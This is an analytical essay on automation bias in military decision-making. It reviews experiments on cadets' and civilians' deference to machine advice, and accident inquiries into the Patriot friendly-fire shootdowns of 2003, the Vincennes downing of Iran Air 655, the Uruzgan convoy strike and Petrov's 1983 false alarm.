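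Some designs change how much the computer helps as the workload changes. In one that Bainbridge described, the computer took over decisions when the operator was controlling the process by hand and had another task waiting. If an autopilot was already helping, the computer took over only when three tasks were waiting. Hawley and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which adjusting the division of work in this way produced better results than keeping it fixed. But every handover takes time, and Bainbridge stressed that the operator must know which tasks the computer is doing and how. Otherwise each may leave a task to the other. An older study she quoted found that people were happy to leave work to the computer when they had little to do but often overrode it when they were busy, which is roughly the reverse of what these designs are meant to achieve.

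Displays can address the losses of information more directly. A battery's screen could show the probability behind each label, the age of each report and any conflicting sensor readings. It could also let the operator call up the returns that the filter removed. Bainbridge recommended keeping at least one source always available for each important kind of information, and not making operators switch between screens to make a single decision. More detail does not always help, though. In one experiment she cited, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's answers. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that better displays reduced the effects of a breakdown, but they had too few experiments to rule it out.

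Armies can also preserve operators' skills by having them work without the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, regular practice in a simulator. A battery on alert can hardly switch off its computer for practice, so its crew would need the simulator. Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but they can have crews solve unfamiliar problems instead of rehearsing a checklist. Bainbridge found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence the system lacked. She also thought that the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would almost never have to intervene.

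## Experiments with cadets and civilians advised by machines

Automation bias occurs when an operator follows a machine's advice despite having evidence that it is wrong. Operators also usually accept mistakes they cannot detect, but that is a different failing. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. To measure either bias or aversion, experimenters need a task with a known answer, so that they can give people good or bad advice and count how many change their minds.

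### Friend or enemy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) built an aircraft-recognition task of this kind for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In 2022, polling firms gave it to about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

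Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They had five untimed practice rounds and found out after each one whether they were right. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. After a participant's first answer, a "team member" usually gave an opinion, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The team member was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Its opinion was right or wrong at random.

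People changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. They did so more often when the task was harder and when the adviser had been thoroughly tested. Their answers also varied with their knowledge of AI and how often they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed 20 per cent of their answers when an AI advised them. The figure was 25 per cent for people with a modest background and 16 per cent for those with the most. The researchers compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

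However, Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their figures don't separate people who corrected a mistake from people who abandoned a right answer, so the curve describes openness to advice better than automation bias. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 got both of the survey's questions about AI completely right.

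Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that the junior military personnel who identify aircraft would do the task differently from the public. They later tested that assumption in *What is Human in Judgment*, with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 the three researchers gave the same task to West Point cadets. They invited all 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offered a tiny amount of course credit, and received 236 completed surveys. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

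The researchers thought either result was possible. Cadets expect to make fast decisions on an automated battlefield and may not know enough about AI to see its limits, which could make them follow it too readily. But West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and its responsible use, which could make them more careful.

The researchers measured automation bias only in the easier rounds in which an AI gave advice. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not always check whether the AI was right.

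| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the trials counted, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to only the trials with wrong advice. It put the chance of following that advice at 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3). These estimates are about twice as high because the AI was wrong about half the time. They are also more useful to a commander,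 who would want to know how often operators will follow the machine's advice when it is wrong.

The figures for rejecting correct advice, 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, probably do not measure algorithm aversion. If the AI was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, it gave them correct advice about 258 times. The researchers recorded 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets rejected almost nine-tenths of that advice. The coding is a likelier explanation, because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then received the same answer from the AI, had no reason to switch and seems to have been counted as rejecting the advice.

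The number of trials supports this reading. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 trials should have included advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. The researchers counted 516. Their conclusion that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice therefore has little support. It is also unclear whether cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms.

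The coding is less of a problem for the finding about wrong advice. Participants who had already made the same mistake as the AI could not switch to its answer. Cadets abandoned fewer correct answers than civilians did, even though they probably had more to abandon because they made fewer mistakes in their first answers.

Cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested, while young members of the public changed 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, with the cadets again lower.) Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. If training had turned cadets into executors who accept whatever the system tells them, they should have followed the AI more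 readily than civilians did and ignored how well it had been tested.

### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin suggest that West Point's training made the cadets more careful, though they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, with about 14 per cent answering both knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent in the original nine-country survey. They were more enthusiastic than the young public about AI's benefits but more sceptical of its accuracy. Among the public, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

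But knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. The model included each person's background in AI, beliefs about it, practice score, age and sex, and none of these had a significant effect once it also accounted for who was a cadet. If cadets resisted bad advice because their courses had taught them about AI, well-informed civilians should have resisted it too. The model might have missed such an effect, because it tested for a steady rise or fall and Horowitz and Kahn had found a curve. Otherwise, some other part of the training or something else about the cadets must explain their resistance.

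Skill at the task is one possible explanation for the gap between the cadets and the young public. The young public got 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got 50, so many of them had apparently not learned to tell the aircraft apart. People who are guessing are sensible to take advice, and this is hardly automation bias, because they cannot read the evidence against it. Cadets got 77 per cent right, so they had their own judgment to rely on. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, which counts against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, because someone who guesses every time has a 19 per cent chance of getting at least four right.

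The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. Chatbots became widespread during that time, and many people saw AI give confident wrong answers. The researchers reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on technology and that the average person had not learned much more about AI by 2025. The first point is fair, but the experiment measured trust in AI as well as recognition of aircraft. The researchers also accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI came from those three years. Young civilians might have done better in 2025 than in 2022.

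The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets had won places at a selective academy, came from one country's army and were mostly men, whereas the public sample came from nine countries and was mostly women. Researchers could better separate the effect of academy training from these differences by testing cadets on arrival and again before graduation, alongside students of the same age at a selective civilian university.

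Even with a perfect comparison group, the researchers could have measured only one of the two kinds of error that make up automation bias. Participants always gave their own answer before receiving the AI's, so the researchers could measure errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. The results therefore have no bearing on an air-defence lieutenant whose software has discarded a real aircraft as clutter. Answering first may also have made participants less prone to automation bias, since they had to examine the aircraft before seeing the AI's answer, whereas the lieutenant usually sees the label and the track together.

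### A robot that answered at random

People followed bad advice far more often in a simulated drone campaign. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments using the simulation, the first with 135 students in a laboratory and the second with 423 American adults online. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

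The researchers wanted people to take the decision seriously, so they showed them pictures of children and of the devastation left by a drone strike. The robot introduced itself as fallible. It did not analyse the photographs, and simply disagreed with the participant in half of the trials.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and online participants did so 67.3 per cent of the time. In those trials, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the online participants' accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Both groups also reversed most of their decisions about whether to fire.

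Some of these reversals corrected a mistake. Holbrook and colleagues do not give the share of correct judgments that people abandoned, but it is possible to estimate it for the students. Take 100 trials in which the robot disagreed, and suppose that 72.1 of the first answers were right, as they were overall. The students reversed 58.3 answers. If *x* of those had been right, the number of right answers at the end was

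*72.1 − x + (58.3 − x) = 53.8*

so *x* is 38.3. The students therefore abandoned about 53 per cent of their correct judgments, and about 72 per cent of their wrong ones. The same sum for the online group gives 70 per cent of correct judgments, but that estimate is doubtful. It implies that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite in both experiments.

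The participants had little basis for disputing the robot's opinion because they could not look at the symbol again. Their average confidence in their first answer was only about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who kept their answer had been more confident than those who deferred to the robot (66 versus 49 among the students). The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Deferring to a partner who seems more capable is reasonable for someone who is unsure, even though it led to worse decisions here.

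Participants would have found it hard to tell that the robot was faulty from how often it disagreed with them, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have done so. If a student was right 72 per cent of the time and a good robot 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were unrelated, they would disagree in about four trials out of twelve, compared with six for this robot.

The experiment is therefore better evidence of how readily people defer to a machine when they cannot check its answer than of automation bias in the strict sense. Real operators often cannot check either, for example when they review a target and see only a machine's summary of it. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. People deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a plain machine with a text box in 65.1 per cent. Most military software is closer to the plain machine.

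Participants were somewhat more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Bad advice to attack may therefore be a little less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire, at least when people have just seen pictures of children.

### Advice on a moral choice

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied how advice affects one of the many military decisions that have no verifiable correct answer. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21.

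The cadets then chose among five options in an imaginary war where they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. One option would kill all the soldiers and spare all the civilians, with about six million deaths. Another would kill all the civilians and spare all the soldiers, with four million deaths. The other three were compromises between these two.

After the cadets made a choice, their assistant sent a written recommendation to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer (20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one). The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their original answer. Nineteen ended more protective of civilians than they began, and only one ended less so.

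The content of the advice seems to have influenced the cadets more than its source. Among cadets with a robot, the share who explained their choice by the number of lives saved fell from 49 per cent after the first recommendation to 22 per cent after the second, while the share who cited the protection of civilians rose from 34 to 59 per cent. Very few wrote that they were simply following the assistant's advice. One objected that the robot "is a computer program and does not know moral correctness". Cadets with a human assistant could be just as dismissive. One called him an idiot, and another could not remember who he was, so the three months of teamwork may have made less of an impression than the researchers had hoped.

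Written explanations are weak evidence of what changed someone's mind, since people may find reasons afterwards for a choice the advice had prompted. The second change is also hard to interpret because all the cadets received the two recommendations in the same order, and no group answered the question three times without advice. The cadets may have found the second recommendation persuasive, or they may have used it as an excuse to return to what they had thought all along. With groups this small, the true difference between a robot's influence and a human's could be as much as 25 percentage points in either direction.

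Still, a short message from an assistant with no authority to give orders moved nearly half of these cadets towards accepting more civilian deaths, even though they had studied military ethics and had time to think. If sacrificing the civilians meant attacking them, soldiers would have to refuse an order to do so.

### Pressing the button

Advice can also change how people feel about a decision. Psychologists began measuring this with autopilots. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012), Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues asked thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert pilots, to supervise a simulated aircraft and steer it away from others in its path. In one condition, participants chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. In the other three, the computer chose the heading, chose and entered it, or did everything while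 the participant watched.

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the command and a message announcing the result. Their estimates grew longer with each increase in automation, which the researchers, relying on the theory of intentional binding, took as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. Participants also rated themselves as less responsible for causing the manoeuvre as the computer did more. In three of the four conditions they pressed the same button at the end, so their feeling of control seems to have depended partly on the choices they made before pressing it. The study was small, with nine trials per person at each level of automation, and the effect on time estimates did not appear at the shortest delay.

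Researchers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy and their colleagues adapted the method to decisions about killing. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 cadets play drone operators. Each cadet saw a grid representing a radar display, with friendly troops in grey and, in two-thirds of trials, one enemy in white. An enemy left alone would kill five friendly soldiers, but a strike might hit friendly troops nearby.

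In the trials that the researchers called "moral", 10, 20 or 30 soldiers stood close to the enemy. The risk that an attack would kill these soldiers ranged from 50 per cent next to the target to 10 per cent five squares away. With 20 soldiers at a 20 per cent risk, an attack would kill four of them on average, one fewer than would die if the participant held fire. At a 30 per cent risk, an attack would kill six on average, so holding fire would be better.

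The cadets did this with three levels of help from a computer. At the lowest level, it only marked the danger area around the enemy. At the next, it also showed the overall risk on a coloured scale, and at the highest it recommended whether to attack. It always recommended the option with the lower expected losses, except in one combination where the expected losses were equal.

The cadets attacked in 54 per cent of the moral trials, and the computer's help did not significantly change how often they attacked. The attack rate is a poor measure of the computer's influence, because seven of the fifteen combinations of troops and risk favoured attacking and seven favoured holding fire. A cadet who followed every recommendation would therefore attack about as often as one who chose at random. The share of choices with the lowest expected losses is more informative. Across all trials, it was 94.1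 per cent with the basic display, 92.6 per cent with the risk scale and 95.8 per cent with recommendations. Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant. Good advice improved decisions slightly, but the experiment could not reveal automation bias because the computer never gave bad advice.

The cadets felt less responsible as the computer did more. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 84 with the basic display to 72 with the risk scale and 59 with recommendations. Their estimates of the delay between their decision and a tone, a measure of their sense of agency, did not change.

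*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025) reports a later experiment in which the same group gave cadets either an aggressive or a conservative AI. The AI's advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either version than with no AI. This experiment tests influence better than the pilot did, because the two AIs leaned in different directions and could not both have been helping cadets towards the same answer.

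In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) then added a deadline and risks to civilians. Thirty-six cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI's recommendation. They rated their responsibility at 69 with the AI and 75 without it, and at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15. The researchers had predicted that people in a hurry would rely too much on the AI. They reported no effect of the AI or the deadline on how often participants attacked, but gave no figures for how often participants followed its advice, so the prediction remains untested in this group. They cite two civilian experiments that support it. In one, people screening luggage accepted many of a computer's wrong recommendations. In the other, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught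 fewer of the computer's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

Lower ratings of responsibility are the most consistent result in the Belgian work, but they do not necessarily mean that the participants had stopped thinking. A cadet who had help with a decision may be judging her role accurately when she takes somewhat less credit or blame for it. Even the lowest average rating, 59, was well on the responsible side of the scale, and nobody showed that the cadets who felt least responsible made worse decisions.

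### Where the results conflict

The studies disagree most about how often people give in to bad advice. Young civilians followed about 18 per cent of the AI's wrong opinions about aircraft, whereas Holbrook's participants gave way in around 60 per cent of disagreements. Part of the gap arises because the first figure includes trials in which the person had already made the AI's mistake. If the civilians' first answers were right only half the time, they abandoned about 36 per cent of their right answers to agree with the AI. That is still well below the estimated 53 per cent for Holbrook's students.

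The task is the most likely reason for the rest of the gap. The aircraft experiment tested people on shapes they could compare with a guide, whereas the drone experiment tested their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Population cannot explain much of the gap, since both groups were civilians and many were of student age. The stakes do not explain it well either. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became warier of algorithms as decisions grew more serious, yet Holbrook's participants deferred more even though imaginary children's lives were at risk. However, none of these researchers varied the stakes while keeping the task the same, which is the only way to isolate the effect of the stakes.

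Population better explains the difference between cadets and civilians who identified the same aircraft, although skill and the date of the survey may account for some of it. Cadets probably don't resist advice in general. In the field study, nearly half of Tossell's cadets changed a moral choice when an assistant suggested doing so, far more than the share of wrong opinions about aircraft that West Point cadets accepted. Cadets seem to resist advice when they can see that the machine is wrong, and to be much more open to persuasion when they have no evidence that settles the question. This fits the redirection hypothesis that decisions depend on the evidence people have. Testing cadets on Holbrook's task would make the conclusion firmer.

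The measures of agency also conflict. Automation weakened intentional binding in the French simulator but not in the Belgian pilot. One possible reason is that soldiers have weaker binding to begin with, since Caspar and colleagues found signs of a reduced sense of agency in junior cadets even when they chose freely. But the cadets in the pilot were in their third and fourth years, and their binding varied with the kind of trial, so it was not too low to change. A more relevant difference is that Berberian's computer took over the choice of heading, while the Belgian computer only made a suggestion, which the cadets could ignore.

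The Belgian experiments also produced conflicting results. Binding was weaker in moral trials than in simple ones in the 2023 pilot, but stronger in the 2025 experiment. Both experiments had cadets play drone operators, so population and stakes do not obviously explain the difference. The conflict adds to the doubts about whether binding measures agency, and it makes the cadets' direct ratings of responsibility the safer evidence.

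Participants in all these experiments had little experience of a machine that is nearly always right, whereas military operators have a great deal. The AI in the aircraft task was wrong half the time, and participants never learned whether its advice had been good. *What is Human in Judgment* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A cadet who rejects eleven out of twelve wrong opinions from an unfamiliar adviser might reject fewer from a system that had been right every day for a year. Her unit may also have a standing procedure that requires her to accept the system's label. If she then follows a wrong label, she is obeying an order, and better training in judging AI would not help her.

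## What accident inquiries found about crews and their displays

American Patriot crews had learned to trust their system's labels before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Within two weeks of the invasion, they had shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles. Its computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They queried its transponder and got no reply. Their rules of engagement allowed them to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and they did. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

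The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. One was the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile. It covered models from around the world and also fitted a Tornado starting its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. Setting such criteria is an example of the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis attributed to system designers.

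The aircraft's encrypted identification system had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment. Most of the battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

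The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The board's estimate is probably better, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

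The rules allowed the crew to fire but did not require it, so they had the discretion to wait, though their training discouraged them from using it. According to the board, Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) also list false targets as something Patriot simulators did not train operators for. The American investigation found no negligence. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) quotes its conclusion that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

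### The Hornet

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Some units put their launchers on standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed on 2 April, when the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," which meant the system could fire again.

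The director wanted only to prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. When the interceptor neared the predicted position, it switched on its own seeker, which found no missile and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

A lieutenant trained in mission command would have understood that a superior who asks for readiness has not yet decided to shoot. The software responded only to the status of the launchers and had no access to the director's purpose. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

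According to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), Central Command's investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for a missile. Their agreement is much weaker confirmation if the same interference misled them all. Operators within each battery also checked each other. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, an executive at Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, explained that two operators confirm targets together and "have exactly the same display up". One might notice that the other had misread a symbol, but neither could tell from the screen that the symbol itself was wrong.

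### Eighteen per cent

American Patriot units fired on eleven targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, which gives the figure Hawley often quotes, that 18 per cent of engagements hit the wrong side. It is easy to misread this as the danger to each pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, so the share that Patriots shot down was

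*2 ÷ 41,000 ≈ 0.005 per cent*

or one flight in 20,500. Both figures are correct. Enemy missiles were so rare that mistakes about a tiny fraction of friendly flights made up almost a fifth of everything the batteries fired at. If the system had been ten times as reliable, with one mistake in every 205,000 flights, about 2 per cent of engagements would still have been against friendly aircraft.

The board concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft. It was also "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed the encrypted identification system, which had performed badly in many exercises.

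The 18 per cent also does not measure the crews' error rate. Calculating that rate requires the number of false labels that crews spotted and rejected, which the published inquiries do not include.

### Automatic in practice

Hawley had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. Its designers had borrowed the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where the computer would have controlled most of the battle. The Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft that were much harder to tell apart, and when it entered service in the 1980s the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left people too little time to control each step. The Army considered this a great success. Afterwards it gave operators less training and staffed the batteries with less experienced crews.

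In 1992 Hawley warned of the danger in an early version of the primer on automation that he and his colleagues published in 2005. At a briefing after the invasion, the Army came close to agreeing with him. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed for situation awareness had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked researchers how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

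Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the crew must approve each launch. In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) counted a decision to shoot, or not to shoot, as human only if it came from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the machine's recommendation.

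By that test, the crew that shot down the Tornado had little control, although they decided to fire. The claim is too strong as a general rule. Hawley was more cautious in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), writing only that poor training combined with extensive automation "can result in" a fully automated system. The Hornet case does not fit the stronger version well. With its launchers on standby, the system could not fire at the false missile until a person gave an order, so human decisions did affect the outcome, though not in the way the director intended.

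Hawley also had a stake in an explanation he had proposed eleven years earlier. But the British board, the Defense Science Board and the Army's own board of inquiry all criticised the training too. The Army's board objected to "rote drills" that left little room for judgment.

These crews behaved much as the executor hypothesis predicts, but the reason seems to be what the Army chose to teach them, not military training as such. If Hawley is right, soldiers who had practised questioning the display would have behaved differently, as the redirection hypothesis implies.

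### What the Army changed

The first remedy was to take firing decisions away from the crews. After the Hornet was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. They did not fire again in that war. The restriction protected pilots, but it would have left the batteries nearly useless against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

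Engineers later replaced the standby workaround with a setting called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents. The Army also tested a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should run an engagement alone. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the course and taught students how to query the system's classifications.

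Deeper changes to training did not last, or never happened. When Hawley and his colleagues observed a test of new Patriot software in 2006, they found that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". His team then demonstrated a course in which expert instructors made operators practise difficult cases repeatedly. The course went well, and units could buy the extra equipment, but Armed Forces Journal describes little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team considered more important. The Army also kept moving people to other jobs before they became proficient. In 2017 Hawley was still seeing the same kind of error in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script.

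Weapon Safe restored the operators' authority over each launch, but it could not give them the knowledge to decide when to withhold consent. The crew that shot down the Tornado had lacked that knowledge.

### The airliner and the data tapes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles and the Navy's counterpart to the Patriot. Aegis recorded what its sensors detected and most of what its operators did, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's memories with the recordings. His report is in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

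| | Ship's recorded data at launch | What the crew reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification code | Mode III only, as an airliner would use | Also Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

The mistake about the code probably began with a separate handset for questioning aircraft. Its operator had aimed it at Bandar Abbas airport, which civilian and military aircraft shared, and it did not automatically follow the airliner after take-off. The handset may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground, helped by weather that carried signals unusually far. The operator announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal voice circuits. Another sailor labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain, and after that several people treated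 the label as fact.

The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. Two medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he had decided an attack was under way, he may have unconsciously rejected evidence that did not fit. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he testified. The large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so the captain, Will Rogers, could not have noticed the error on them.

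Rogers had little time to investigate. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. He learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. The aircraft had not answered repeated warnings and was flying towards him.

Rogers had planned to engage at 20 nautical miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was emitting no military radar signals. One officer had jumped up and suggested that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The crew also had the airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late.

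People on another American ship, the frigate USS *Sides*, assessed the same aircraft differently. Two of them thought it was a civilian flight and remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain judged it no threat to his ship and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been "pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an attacker could also climb, use a civilian code and fly along an airway. Crowe is right that none of this evidence proved the aircraft was harmless, but a report that an aircraft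 is diving at his ship may sway an undecided captain, and Rogers listed the reported descent among his reasons for firing.

The crew did not reject a machine's advice, because Aegis had given none. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that Aegis identified the airliner as civilian, but the official investigation contradicts this. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. It held the correct altitude and code, and people had to interpret them.

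### Hours of video in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, an American drone crew spent more than three hours watching three vehicles carry civilians through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The pilot and camera operator were in Nevada, a team of video analysts was in Florida, and the special forces commander they were supporting was in Uruzgan, several miles from the convoy.

The analysts reported seeing children. The drone crew doubted it, and discussed whether the figures might be teenagers old enough to fight. As the report passed between the teams, "children" became "adolescents", and the commander eventually came to believe that the vehicles held a large group of men of military age. Nobody had positively identified the weapons the crew thought they had seen. The convoy had turned away from the American troops, which the crew took as an attempt to outflank the troops. The commander authorised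 a helicopter attack on the convoy, which killed between 15 and 23 people, according to different counts.

Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the US military, criticised the drone crew for inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, and the command posts for failing to analyse the information they received. The commander had the authority to decide, but he knew about the convoy mainly from other people's descriptions.

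The *Vincennes* crew had minutes and the Uruzgan drone crew had hours, so a shortage of time cannot explain both mistakes. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to test the first interpretation, and the drone crew mostly used it to collect details that seemed to confirm theirs. Neither crew needed a computer's recommendation to go wrong. A person summarising information for someone else can leave out the uncertainty, just as software can when it turns a probability into a label.

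### What Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, and the system had identified it as the flames of rocket engines.

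Petrov said in later interviews that he had expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Specialists saw no missiles in the satellite's images, although the light conditions made this weak evidence. Ground radars had not detected any either, but Petrov did not claim to have been sure.

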